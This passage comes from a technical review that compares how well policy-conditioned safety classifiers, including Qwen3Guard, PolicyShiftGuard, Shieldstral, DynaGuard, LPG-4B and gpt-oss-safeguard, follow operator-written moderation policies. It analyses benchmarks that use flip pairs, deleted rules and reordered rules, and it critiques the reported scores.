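Qwen3Guard uses a coarser scale with three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) defines content as controversial if its harmfulness depends on context or if different applications may disagree about whether it is harmful. The operator treats controversial items as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

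The Qwen Team had few examples of controversial content, so they used differences between a stricter and a looser model to label it. They split their training data in half and trained both models on one half, varying the proportion of safe to unsafe examples to make one model stricter. Both models then labelled the other half, and the team marked any item that received two different labels as controversial. They repeated this with the halves swapped, then used a larger model to correct errors in the labels.

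The paper reports that doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive, but later describes the strict model as the one that received extra safe examples. The later description is probably a mistake, since a model trained mostly on safe examples usually becomes less likely to label something unsafe.

Both models learned the same policy from the same labels in different proportions, so their disagreements mark items near the boundary of a single standard. Real policies may disagree on different items. For example, if the labels consistently marked explicit but consensual sexual stories as unsafe, both models would confidently block them and the resulting label would be "unsafe", even though many platforms allow such stories.

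The extra label still helps when a policy is clearly stricter or looser than the Qwen Team's own. On ToxicChat, a public test set with lenient labels, a version without it had an F1 of 0.71, while loose mode reached 0.81. On Aegis, whose labels are stricter, strict mode raised F1 from 0.86 to 0.91. But the operator has to know which mode suits the policy, since strict mode scored only 0.66 on ToxicChat.

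Wang and Li object that an operator must accept or reject the whole controversial group. The FlexBench results for prompts support this objection. In the moderate regime, Qwen3Guard scored 0.71 in strict mode and 0.65 in loose mode, compared with 0.75 when Ding and colleagues tuned a cut-off on its probabilities. On answers, loose mode scored higher in all three regimes, including the strict one, where strict mode should have done better.

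### Several scales at once

A single scale also requires people to agree on which content is worse. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed 1,696 internet users in eight countries for *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (2021) and found significant differences in which content they considered more severe. A company could fit a separate ranking for each country, but every operator in a country would still have to accept that country's ranking.

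Separate cut-offs for each category give operators more choice. If an operator can set each of Microsoft's four categories to start blocking at low, medium or high severity, there are 3^4 = 81 combinations, compared with three for a single setting that covers all four. Some combinations are strict in one category and lenient in another, which a single setting doesn't allow. For example, a war game forum might allow graphic violence but block even mild sexual content. *PGuard* (2026) uses 29 categories, with separate cut-offs for users' questions and the model's answers. In one version, the cut-offs for text questions range from 10% to 87%.

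Category cut-offs can separate items within a category only by severity. Policy B, from the earlier example of 100 posts, protects only three of the ten groups, but attacks on any of the ten would fall under "hate". On the ranking used there, any cut-off low enough to block microaggressions against the three groups also blocks threats against the other seven. Even with a perfect severity score, no cut-off gets more than 18 of the 30 disputed posts right, and blocking none of them also gets 18 right.

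The developer could make Policy B possible by adding a separate scale for each group. But they would have to choose the groups before training the model, and the next operator might want to exempt song lyrics or posts that quote an insult in order to report it. A written policy can state such an exception in one sentence, though this only works if the model follows it.

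## The same item under different policies

The most direct way to check whether a model follows its policy is to show it a flip pair, which is one item under two policies that require opposite decisions. Three projects released in 2026 use flip pairs or a close variant, two for images and one mainly for text.

### PolicyShiftBench

Song and colleagues released PolicyShiftBench in July 2026. It has 2,000 cases, each of which pairs one of 265 images with a set of policies. An image appears in 7.55 cases on average, and all but three images should be blocked in some cases and allowed in others.

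The 28 policies cover seven subjects: nudity, violence and self-harm, drugs and alcohol, brands and copyright, cultural taboos, privacy, and text in images. Each policy belongs to a setting, such as a medical reference site, a news archive or a children's service. A case contains one policy for each subject, and the model must block the image if any of the seven blocks it.

Software computed the label for each case. Three models that can read images first answered 53 yes-or-no questions about each picture, such as whether it shows a tattoo, a licence plate or a real weapon, and the majority answer counted. Each policy also exists as an executable rule, which the software applies to those answers. For example, the rule for a mainstream social network blocks an image if it shows hard drugs, cannabis or tobacco.

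CoPE's labels could reflect the labelling model's own judgement of harm. In PolicyShiftBench, models only describe what a picture shows, which leaves less room for that error, but they can still misidentify objects. If they all identify a glass of apple juice as beer, the label may be wrong under every policy that mentions alcohol. All three models agreed on 97.5% of the answers, and human reviewers judged 95% of the labels they checked to be reasonable.

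### The Policy Shift Score

This example uses an invented picture of a man drinking beer in a bar. The benchmark's four policies on drugs and alcohol treat it differently. The last two columns show a model that always blocks and a model that makes one mistake.

| Policy | What it blocks | Correct decision | Always blocks | One mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream social network | Hard drugs, cannabis, tobacco | allow | block | block |
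| Strict wellness service | All of that, alcohol, and most medicines | block | block | block |
| Region with legal cannabis | Hard drugs | allow | block | allow |
| Online pharmacy | Hard drugs, and anyone consuming a substance | block | block | block |
| **F1** | | | 67% | 80% |
| **Correct flip pairs** | | | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Two policies block the picture and two allow it, which makes four flip pairs. The model that always blocks finds every violation, and half of its flags are correct, so its F1 is 67%. That score looks fair, but the model gets one side of every flip pair wrong. The other model is wrong only under the social network's policy, so it fails the two pairs that include that policy.

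Song and colleagues' Policy Shift Score (PSS) counts a flip pair as correct only if the model gets both sides right. They group the cases that share an image and a subject, calculate the share of correct flip pairs in each group, and average over the groups:

PSS = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_G) / G

Here s₁ is the share of correct pairs in the first group, and G is the number of groups with at least one flip pair. If the test contained only the picture of the beer drinker, the two models would have PSS of 0% and 50%. Averaging over groups stops an image that appears under many policies from dominating the score.

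A model that answered at random with even odds would get both cases in a pair right a quarter of the time, so its PSS would be about 25%. A score below that means the model tends to repeat its answer when the policy changes.

### Results

Song and colleagues trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, in versions with three and seven billion parameters. They split the benchmark into two sets of 1,000 cases, one using 16 policies that PolicyShiftGuard had trained on and the other using 12 that it had not. The other models had not trained on either set, so the distinction matters only for PolicyShiftGuard. All scores below are percentages.

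| Model | Familiar policies: F1 | PSS | Held-out policies: F1 | PSS | Average PSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 29.2 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 63.6 | 4.2 | 54.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.0 | 9.5 | 12.1 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 61.7 | 32.1 | 37.1 | 22.6 | 27.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.5 | 25.7 | 27.0 | 11.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 57.8 | 48.4 | 45.5 |
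| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0 | 45.4 | 74.2 | 55.9 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 85.6 | 79.0 | 47.8 | 50.5 | 64.8 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 73.8 | 67.0 | 70.4 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL, a safety classifier that reasons before it answers, has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 on familiar policies, but its PSS is only 4.2, and it behaves much like the model that always blocks. None of the six specialised safety classifiers in the comparison had an average PSS above 10.5, well below the coin's 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored below 25. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash clearly respond to the policy, but each still gets at least one side of a flip wrong about half the time.

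PolicyShiftGuard-7B was trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the training raised average PSS from 4.8 to 72.1. Its F1 advantage over Gemini 3 Flash comes entirely from familiar policies. On held-out policies, Gemini has a higher F1, but PolicyShiftGuard-7B has a higher PSS. The smaller version's F1 falls from 85.6 on familiar policies to 47.8 on held-out ones.

One unusual policy accounts for a good part of these falls. The held-out privacy policy, meant for a service that verifies identities, blocks every image without an identity document or a bank card. Both familiar privacy policies block identity documents, so the new one reverses a rule that PolicyShiftGuard had learned. The 7B version was right in 15% of the 150 privacy cases and the 3B version in 11%, compared with 92% for Gemini 3 Flash. Without those cases, accuracy under held-out policies would rise from 70% to about 80% for the 7B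 version and from 61% to 70% for the 3B version. Under familiar policies, the 7B version scored 86% and the 3B version 87%.

A policy that reverses the earlier ones is a good test of whether a model reads the policy it is given, but it does not lie between them. The smaller gaps are probably a better guide to how a model would apply intermediate policies.

The privacy cases lower F1 but probably have little or no effect on PSS. The held-out set contains only one policy each for privacy, nudity and text in images, so switching held-out policies cannot flip an image's label on those subjects. This would explain how the 7B version's held-out PSS (70.4) can be slightly above its accuracy (69.9%). The held-out PSS also rests on few images. The published scores are consistent with about 93 groups in total, so a score of 70 has a margin of error of roughly nine points.

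### Boundary pairs and the pair loss

Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard in two stages. In the first, they used 3,000 cases with the familiar policies, and varied the order and numbering of the policies so that the model could not rely on their position. In the second, they used 1,908 boundary pairs, which are flip pairs made for training, and wrote 14 more policies, two for each subject.

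CoPE's training data also contain the same post under contradictory policies, but each example counts separately in training. Song and colleagues' pair loss compares the two sides directly:

L_pair = max(0, m − (s_block − s_allow))

Here s_block is the model's score for "violating" under the policy that blocks the image, s_allow is its score under the policy that allows it, and m is the target gap between the two scores. Suppose m is 2 and the model blocks any image with a score above 0. If s_block is 1.5 and s_allow is 1.2, the model blocks the image under both policies. The gap is 0.3, so the pair loss is 1.7. Raising or lowering both scores by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the model can reduce it only by responding to the difference between the policies.

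The pair loss alone does not ensure that each answer is correct. If an image scores 5 under one policy and 3 under the other, the gap of 2 gives no pair loss, but the model still blocks the image under both. Other terms in the training objective push each answer towards its correct label.

Removing the pair loss from the second stage cut average F1 by 17.7 points for the 7B version and 10.6 points for the 3B version. These figures overstate the method's benefit, because the second stage without the pair loss left both versions worse than they were after the first. Comparing the full second stage with the first gives a better idea of what boundary pairs added.

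| Version | Training | Familiar policies: F1 | PSS | Held-out policies: F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | First stage only | 85.2 | 76.2 | 46.4 | 52.2 |
| 3B | Both stages | 85.6 | 79.0 | 47.8 | 50.5 |
| 7B | First stage only | 87.8 | 83.1 | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| 7B | Both stages | 86.8 | 73.8 | 67.0 | 70.4 |

The 7B version gained 9 points of F1 and 13 points of PSS under held-out policies, and lost 9 points of PSS under familiar ones. That is a good trade for an operator who writes new policies. The 3B version hardly changed. Boundary pairs may help only models that can already use the policy text, though two models are too few to establish this.

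Varying the order and numbering of policies in the first stage also had mixed effects. It raised average F1 by 7.2 points for the 7B version and 1.2 points for the 3B version, but lowered the 7B version's held-out PSS by 9.7 points.

### Written-out reasoning

General models with no training on the benchmark's policies had a higher average PSS when they reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. The score rose from 18.6 to 29.8 for Qwen3.5-35B and from 4.4 to 17.8 for the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. But the smaller model's F1 fell from 47.4 to 31.6, apparently because it blocked far fewer images. With reasoning, the larger model took 13 seconds per case instead of 0.12, and the smaller one took 20 seconds.

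For PolicyShiftGuard, reasoning made the results worse. After the first stage, the 7B version had an average F1 of 72.9 when trained to give only the verdict and 64.0 when trained to reason first. After the second stage, the scores were 76.9 and 64.6.

Song and colleagues conclude that training a model to give the verdict directly works better than training it to reason first, but their comparison has two weaknesses. The reasoning in the training data was written by a model that already knew the correct label and had to justify it in three sentences, rather than work out an unknown answer. In the second stage, the version that reasoned also trained by reinforcement learning, while the other trained on boundary pairs with the pair loss, so the gap between them at that stage reflects more than the reasoning.

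### Which held-out policies are intermediate

The policies in PolicyShiftBench differ by setting. A medical site allows nudity that a family service blocks, but it may also block kissing that a lingerie shop allows. A held-out policy therefore does not necessarily lie between two policies that the model trained on. Because the rules are executable, anyone can use the published catalogue to work out which held-out policies do.

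Only two of the twelve do, and both concern cultural taboos:

| Policy | Role | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Western, liberal | First-stage training | Offensive gestures |
| Mediterranean lifestyle | Second-stage training | Offensive gestures, taboo acts |
| Southeast Asian Buddhist | Second-stage training | Offensive gestures, taboo acts, alcohol |
| **Japanese, traditional** | Held out | Offensive gestures, taboo acts, tattoos |
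| **Hindu** | Held out | Offensive gestures, taboo acts, beef |
| Halal and kosher | Held out | Pork, alcohol |
| Global, neutral | First-stage training | All of the above |

The Japanese and Hindu policies are intermediate because they block everything the Western policy blocks and nothing the global policy allows. The halal and kosher policy is not intermediate, because it permits offensive gestures, which the Western policy blocks. The Japanese and Hindu policies each block something the other allows, so no single strictness scale could reproduce both.

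The other policies do not fall between the training policies. The one for regions with legal cannabis is more lenient than any training policy on drugs. An anti-spam policy blocks web links, which both training policies on text allow. A policy for news archives is another that would qualify but for a single exception. It allows images of self-harm in medical education, which every training policy on violence blocks.

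The benchmark's most relevant figures for intermediate policies are those on cultural taboos, and they are encouraging for PolicyShiftGuard-7B. It was 83.7% accurate under the two familiar policies (92 cases) and 80.8% under the three held-out ones (255 cases), a difference that could easily be chance. The 3B version's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 73.3%. On the same held-out cases, GPT-5.4 was 71.0% accurate and Gemini 3 Flash was 83.1% accurate.

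The published accuracy combines the two intermediate policies with the halal and kosher one, so accuracy on either intermediate policy could be much lower than the average. The middle range was also not entirely new to the model. The Japanese policy is the Mediterranean policy plus tattoos, and the Hindu policy is the Mediterranean policy plus beef. Across all subjects, six of the twelve held-out policies differ by a single condition from one of the 14 policies written for the second stage. A decisive test would have kept every policy that close to a held-out one out of training.

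Song and colleagues have released the images, rules and code needed for most of that test. Running it would require training again without the Mediterranean and Buddhist policies and reporting accuracy separately for the Japanese and Hindu ones. The rules also make it easy to add policies. The Western and global policies disagree on five things: taboo acts, tattoos, beef, pork and alcohol. Blocking or allowing each gives 2^5 = 32 policies, including the two extremes, and software could label every image under all of them.

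### Training on one level of strictness

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues) introduced the benchmark SafeEditBench in March 2026. It has about 60 pairs of images, each with a harmful picture and a copy in which an image editor changed only the harmful part, for instance by turning a gun into a camera. People labelled every image under five policies written by Google's Gemini, from L1 (most permissive) to L5 (most restrictive).

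Some of the policies are odd on purpose. L1 blocks none of the images, while L5 blocks 59% of them and forbids even a picture of a kiss. L2 allows sexual content but bans gore and the promotion of self-harm. L3 and L4 are closer to ordinary social norms.

Piao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They report F1 scores as percentages, except under L1, where nothing is a violation and they report accuracy.

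| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Fine-tuning on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on L4 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 38.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
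| Reinforcement learning on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

Fine-tuning on L1, where every training label is "safe", produced a model that allowed everything. This is expected, because the model could fit these labels without using the policy or even the image. Fine-tuning on L4 raised accuracy under L1 and lowered F1 under L5, as if the model had become more lenient in general.

Fine-tuning on L5 lowered the score by about 7 points under L1 and 1 point under L2. These drops are less severe than Piao and colleagues describe. Scores under L3 and L4 rose slightly. Reinforcement learning changed no score by more than about 5 points. Under L5, a model that blocked every image would have an F1 of 74%, and only the model fine-tuned on L5 did better.

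The missing experiment is to train a model on L1 and L5 together and test it on L2, L3 and L4. This would test the claim about intermediate policies almost directly. L1 blocks none of these images, so a policy lies between L1 and L5 on this collection if it allows every image that L5 allows. The human labels would show whether L2, L3 and L4 do. They may not, because Gemini wrote each policy with its own categories of violation.

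Piao and colleagues also offer a training method, SafeGuard-VL. Its full version first teaches a model to describe harmful images in detail, then uses reinforcement learning with a policy in the input. They report SafeEditBench results only for two versions that skip the first step. One averaged 49.4 across the five policies and the other 45.6, compared with 48.7 for the untrained model. Song and colleagues later tested the lower-scoring version on PolicyShiftBench, where its average PSS was 4.0, slightly below the untrained model's 4.8.

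PolicyShiftGuard-7B did much better on SafeEditBench, with an average of 61.7. This is evidence that its training carries over to policies that other people wrote and that look quite different from those it was trained on. The published average doesn't show how much of the gain came from the three middle policies.

### One text and two neighbouring categories

Shieldstral, a classifier released in July 2026, applies a similar idea to kinds of harm. It takes a question such as "Does this content promote violence?" instead of a full policy and returns a score for "yes". Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues built it from Ministral 3B, a small general model, using about 54 million training examples (*Shieldstral*, 2026). About 4.4 million of these train it to distinguish neighbouring categories.

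To make these examples, a language model takes a harmless text and two neighbouring categories, such as physical violence and kidnapping. It rewrites the text to fit the first category but not the second, and writes a question about each category. The rewritten text then appears twice in training, with the answer "yes" to the question about the first category and "no" to the question about the second. A model that answers "yes" to anything harmful gets half of these examples wrong.

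The test instead holds the question fixed and changes the text. For example, the model might have to decide whether a text describes deliberate physical harm, first for a text about an assault and then for one about a kidnapping. Calvi and colleagues designed the test's 52 narrowest categories separately from the 73 used in training, with different names and boundaries. They used a validation set made in the same way to measure the effect of each step.

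| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety data only | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 |
| Public data and neighbouring categories | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 |
| Merged model | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 |

The rise from 61.1 to 84.4 is weaker evidence for training on contrasting questions than it looks, because about 62% of the validation examples have the answer "yes". (The untrained model always answered "no" and was right 37.8% of the time.) A model that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of about 77%, better than the model trained on public data. The model in the second row had become much more willing to flag harmful content, but its precision and recall imply that it still wrongly said "yes" to about half of the texts from neighbouring categories.

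Calvi and colleagues brought the rate of wrong "yes" answers down to about 12% by merging the parameters of three models: the one trained on all the data, the one trained only on public data, and a general instruction-following version of Ministral. The contrasting examples clearly contributed, since the merged model beats every version without them, but they did not produce the result alone.

On the final test, which used different language models to write the texts, Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which has nearly seven times as many parameters and writes out its reasoning, scored 94.1. A small model can evidently apply categories with unfamiliar boundaries almost as well as a much larger one.

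Applying a stricter or looser definition of the same harm is a different task. Calvi and colleagues deliberately separated the test categories by type of harm, not severity, so no pair of questions tests whether the model can block only threats under one policy and both threats and insults under another. They included instructions to be strict, moderate or lenient in the training data, but matched the level to the source of the data. For example, they paired attempts to trick a chatbot with strict instructions and ordinary dialogue with lenient ones. The model could learn from this how to treat each kind of data without learning how a change in the standard affects the decision about a given text.

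## Removing, reordering and rewording the rules

The two policies in a flip pair often differ in several ways, so a model can get both verdicts right without finding the clause that decides the case. Changing only that clause is a more exact check. Suppose a chatbot offers a customer a discount, and its operator deletes the only rule against discounts. The verdict should change from "violation" to "safe". If the operator instead reorders the rules, or rewords them without changing their meaning, the verdict should stay the same.

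Operators often make an intermediate policy by deleting clauses from a strict one, so a model has to handle deletions correctly. In the earlier example of 100 posts, the model should stop flagging posts 39 to 50 when the ban on microaggressions is deleted from the restrictive policy. If it keeps flagging most of them, it is still applying the restrictive policy.

### DynaGuard and DynaBench

DynaGuard is a family of models that read an operator's rules and a conversation between a user and a chatbot, then decide whether the chatbot broke any of the rules. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues trained them from Alibaba's general Qwen3 models (*DynaGuard*, 2025). Many of the rules have little to do with harm. For example, one forbids discounts, and another allows returns only for orders placed in the last 60 days.

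The researchers wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with the help of language models, and combined these into 40,000 policies of up to 103 rules each. Language models then wrote a conversation for each policy. GPT-4o labelled the conversations one rule at a time, because general models are most reliable when they judge a single rule. A conversation counted as a violation if the chatbot broke any rule. Human annotators checked 743 of the harder examples and agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

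The accompanying test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations and uses none of the training rules. Its policies are longer than those in training and average 13.8 rules. Some policies forbid language that ordinary lists of harms allow, while others allow what those lists might forbid, such as anatomical terms in a medical setting. A model that relied on its built-in standard would get such cases wrong.

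DynaGuard's 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 0.73 on this test, compared with 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.61 for the Qwen3 model it was trained from and 0.13 for Llama Guard 3. In a separate experiment, Hoover and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on ordinary safety data, which raised its F1 from 0.27 to 0.33. With their own data instead, its F1 rose to 0.75. Training on written rules helped the model apply new rules.

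But each conversation in DynaGuard's training data is paired with its own policy, so no text has opposite labels under different policies, as some texts do in CoPE's data. In some conversations, the user tries to talk the chatbot into breaking a rule. A model could learn that a chatbot that gives in has probably broken a rule, and it would often be right without finding that rule in the policy.

### Removing only the violated rule

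Nanxi Li, Zhengyue Zhao and Chaowei Xiao tested this in *LPG*, the May 2026 paper that also included the control with all the rules removed. They took conversations that violate a policy and deleted only the rules that the chatbot had broken, so the correct verdict became "safe".

Qwen3-4B, a general model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned in writing first. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%. If DynaGuard-8B treated the 12 microaggressions the same way, it would still block about eight of them after an operator deleted the clause against them.

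Li, Zhao and Xiao conclude that general models retain the ability to reason about policies and that specialised training "eroded" it. Their results don't establish this, because they compared DynaGuard-8B with a smaller model that behaved differently before any such training. They did not test Qwen3-8B, the model DynaGuard-8B was trained from. Comparing DynaGuard-4B with Qwen3-4B would have been a fairer test.

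The percentages may also cover different conversations for each model. With the full policy, Qwen3-4B's accuracy of 63% and F1 of 0.27 imply that it correctly flagged fewer than 40 of the 543 conversations, while DynaGuard-8B correctly flagged about 100. A verdict can change to "safe" only if the model first flagged the conversation, so Qwen3-4B's figure is probably based on those few conversations, which may be the most obvious violations. The 28-point gap is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the models may have been tested on cases of different difficulty.

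Another possible explanation is that a remaining rule still covers the case. For example, a policy might ban discounts and also ban any promise that costs the company money. A conversation that offers a discount would still violate the policy after the ban on discounts is deleted, and a model would be right to keep flagging it. But overlapping rules would lower every model's figure, and Qwen3-4B reached 82% with reasoning, so they probably don't explain most of DynaGuard's failures.

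DynaGuard might also have done better if it had written out its reasoning, which it can do on request. Li, Zhao and Xiao classify it as a non-reasoning model. Reasoning helped Qwen3-4B here and general models in Song and colleagues' tests, but it made PolicyShiftGuard worse.

Li, Zhao and Xiao ran the deletion test on only one specialised model, DynaGuard, and they were presenting a competitor to it. Other evidence suggests that DynaGuard does use the text of new rules. Hoover and colleagues had DynaGuard check another model's answers against instructions DynaGuard had not trained on, and asked the other model to revise any answer that broke them. This raised the share of correct answers from 57.3% to 63.8%, while three other safety classifiers brought no improvement.

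Most plausibly, DynaGuard can use a rule's text but often relies on how the conversation looks. It may never have learned to rely on the text instead, because its training data rarely required that. Developers could fill this gap by adding copies of the training conversations with the violated rule deleted and the label changed to "safe".

### Changing the order

Li, Zhao and Xiao tested the effect of rule order using GuardSet-X, a collection in which a single rule determines each label. They compared the original order with others, including the reverse. GuardReasoner-3B is a safety classifier that writes out its reasoning.

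| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, other orders | Items with a consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.7% |

When the rules were reordered, DynaGuard-8B lost more accuracy than any other model, but it changed its verdict on fewer items than Qwen3-4B did. Most of its changes must have been from right to wrong, whereas Qwen3-4B's corrections and new errors largely cancelled out. DynaGuard was still slightly more accurate than Qwen3-4B after the reordering. The original order may have helped DynaGuard, for instance if the decisive rule tended to appear in a similar place. GuardReasoner-3B became more accurate when the order changed, which doesn't suggest careful reading either.

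The standard deviations of the consistency figures, between 31 and 47 points, add no information beyond the averages, though the researchers also treat their large size as a sign of arbitrary verdicts. Each item is either consistent or not, so the average determines the standard deviation. An average of 80%, for example, gives a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.40, or 40 points.

If a model is sensitive to the order of the rules, deleting a clause is riskier, because every later clause moves up and the verdict could change on a post that the deleted clause has nothing to do with. An operator can check for this sensitivity without labelled examples by shuffling the rules and counting how many verdicts change. Frequent changes are a clear warning, though a model whose verdicts stay the same may still be wrong.

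### Training on a new list of rules each time

To make a model depend on the rules, Li, Zhao and Xiao trained a version of Qwen3-4B called Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG-4B). They built about 40,000 training examples from seven collections, including DynaBench's training data and GuardSet-X. Each conversation comes with a freshly drawn and shuffled list of rules, which always includes any rule that the chatbot broke. 30% of the lists also contain rules from another collection. The model can't rely on a rule's position or memorise a fixed list, because it almost never sees the same list twice.

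LPG-4B also has to give the number of each violated rule, as in "unsafe, policy 3". Before answering, it takes ten reasoning steps without writing anything. At each step, it feeds a list of numbers from its last layer back in as its next input, instead of a word as in written reasoning. Training pushes the first four steps to represent what the user wants and the other six to represent the relevant rules, using written explanations from a larger model that had been given the correct verdict. LPG-4B averaged 0.75 seconds per conversation, compared with 8.4 seconds for Qwen3-4B with written-out reasoning.

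The models were tested on DynaBench and on an altered copy of it, with the rules shuffled in half the examples and the violated rules deleted in 30% of the violations.

| Model | Original DynaBench: accuracy | Altered copy: accuracy | Altered copy: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.9% | 63.1% | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 67.4% | 65.0% | 0.55 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 71.8% | 59.5% | 0.53 |
| DynaGuard-8B | – | 71.8% | 0.57 |
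| LPG-4B | 73.9% | 72.2% | 0.59 |

DynaGuard-4B lost 12 points of accuracy on the altered copy and LPG-4B lost less than two, so the new training seems to make a model of this size less dependent on the original lists. (Qwen3-4B gained accuracy because it labels nearly everything safe, and the altered copy contains more safe conversations.) But LPG-4B beat DynaGuard-8B on the altered copy by about two conversations. LPG-4B's overall advantage comes mostly from GuardSet-X, where it scored 96.9% after training on other examples from the same collection. On PolicyGuardBench, which neither model had trained on, LPG-4B had an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.77 for DynaGuard-4B.

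The training data probably helped more than the hidden reasoning. A version of LPG-4B without the ten hidden reasoning steps was 68.1% accurate on the altered copy, about nine points above DynaGuard-4B, which is built on the same underlying model. Adding the steps raised accuracy by another four points.

Li, Zhao and Xiao did not report LPG-4B's results on their deletion test, and a single score for the altered copy mixes the effects of deleting and shuffling rules. So it isn't clear how often their model changes its verdict when the violated rule is deleted. Their training lists always include the violated rule, and they describe no training conversations with that rule deleted. LPG-4B may therefore have had as little training as DynaGuard in allowing conversations that only a deleted rule would forbid.

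### The same policy in other words

An operator who writes an intermediate policy from scratch will probably word it differently from both the permissive and the restrictive policy. If wording affects the verdicts, the operator can't tell which changes in the verdicts come from the rules. Chakrabarti and colleagues included reworded policies in CoPE's training data, but general models haven't had this training.

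In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini several versions of a moderation policy with nearly the same meaning. The model sorted users' music playlist requests into "not violating" and categories such as hate and self-harm. Accuracy was highest with a version that used sections and bullet points and lowest with a wordy one. Putting the policy in a data format such as JSON or XML also affected accuracy.

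Two versions of the policy, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, had average accuracies of 78.90% and 78.97%, yet the model sorted some requests differently under each. An operator who compared only the averages would consider the versions interchangeable, although they would block different users. Palla and colleagues don't report how many requests changed category, or how many change when the model receives an identical policy twice, so some of the disagreement could be random variation.

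The effect of rewording varies greatly between models. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reworded a short, general instruction to flag unsafe content and tested four small models on three datasets. On a dataset of questions that sound dangerous, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless ones with the original instruction and 49% with the reworded one. For Gemma 2 9B, the model that CoPE-A was built on, the figures were 34% and 35%.

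Gemma was much more sensitive to the answer format. The models answered with a letter, A to flag and B to allow. When Hu swapped the letters, Gemma's false-alarm rate on descriptions of moral and immoral acts fell from 26% to 4%, while the share of violations it missed rose from 6% to 46%. From those numbers alone, an operator might think the policy had become much more lenient. A long policy with definitions could keep a model's standard more consistent than a general instruction does, but Hu did not test one in this experiment.

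Models can also respond too little to text that should matter. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examined eight language models and moderation systems on reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group now use with pride. Only the systems that take a policy as input could be steered, and even in those, adding explicit definitions changed the explanations more than the decisions.

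### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. It made both by further training its openly available gpt-oss models. The models write out their reasoning before giving each label, and the operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) measures multi-policy accuracy. The model receives several policies at once and gets credit for a text only if it labels that text correctly under all of them, so two correct labels out of three score nothing.

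| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal model) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

These scores are low partly because the measure requires a model to be right under every policy. If a model is right with probability a under each of k policies, and its errors are independent, it gets all of them right with probability aᵏ. A score of 46.3% would then mean 86% accuracy per policy with five policies, or 93% with ten. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, and errors on the same text are probably related, so the accuracy per policy could be quite different.

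The comparison with gpt-oss is more informative because it shows each model before and after specialised training. The larger model gained 14 points and the smaller one 11. Specialised training evidently doesn't have to make a model worse at reading policies, as Li, Zhao and Xiao suspect it did with DynaGuard. But the policies and labels are OpenAI's own, and the company hasn't said how closely they resemble the ones it used in training. On two public datasets, where each model worked from one set of instructions, the larger model's F1 rose by only about 0.03.

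Under multi-policy accuracy, as under the Policy Shift Score, a model gets credit for an item only if it gives several correct answers about it. But the policies in OpenAI's test could cover different subjects, which would make them easy to tell apart, as in Zentropi's example of the incompetent colleague. To measure how well gpt-oss-safeguard applies intermediate policies, OpenAI would have to report results for policies on one subject that classify the same texts differently.

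OpenAI acknowledges that the model is too slow and costly to run on everything a large platform publishes. In its own products, it uses smaller classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait. OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can include invented material that doesn't reflect the supplied policy, so citing the right clause doesn't prove that the clause determined the verdict. A better check would be to delete the clause, run the model again and see whether the verdict changes.

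### Exceptions in a long policy

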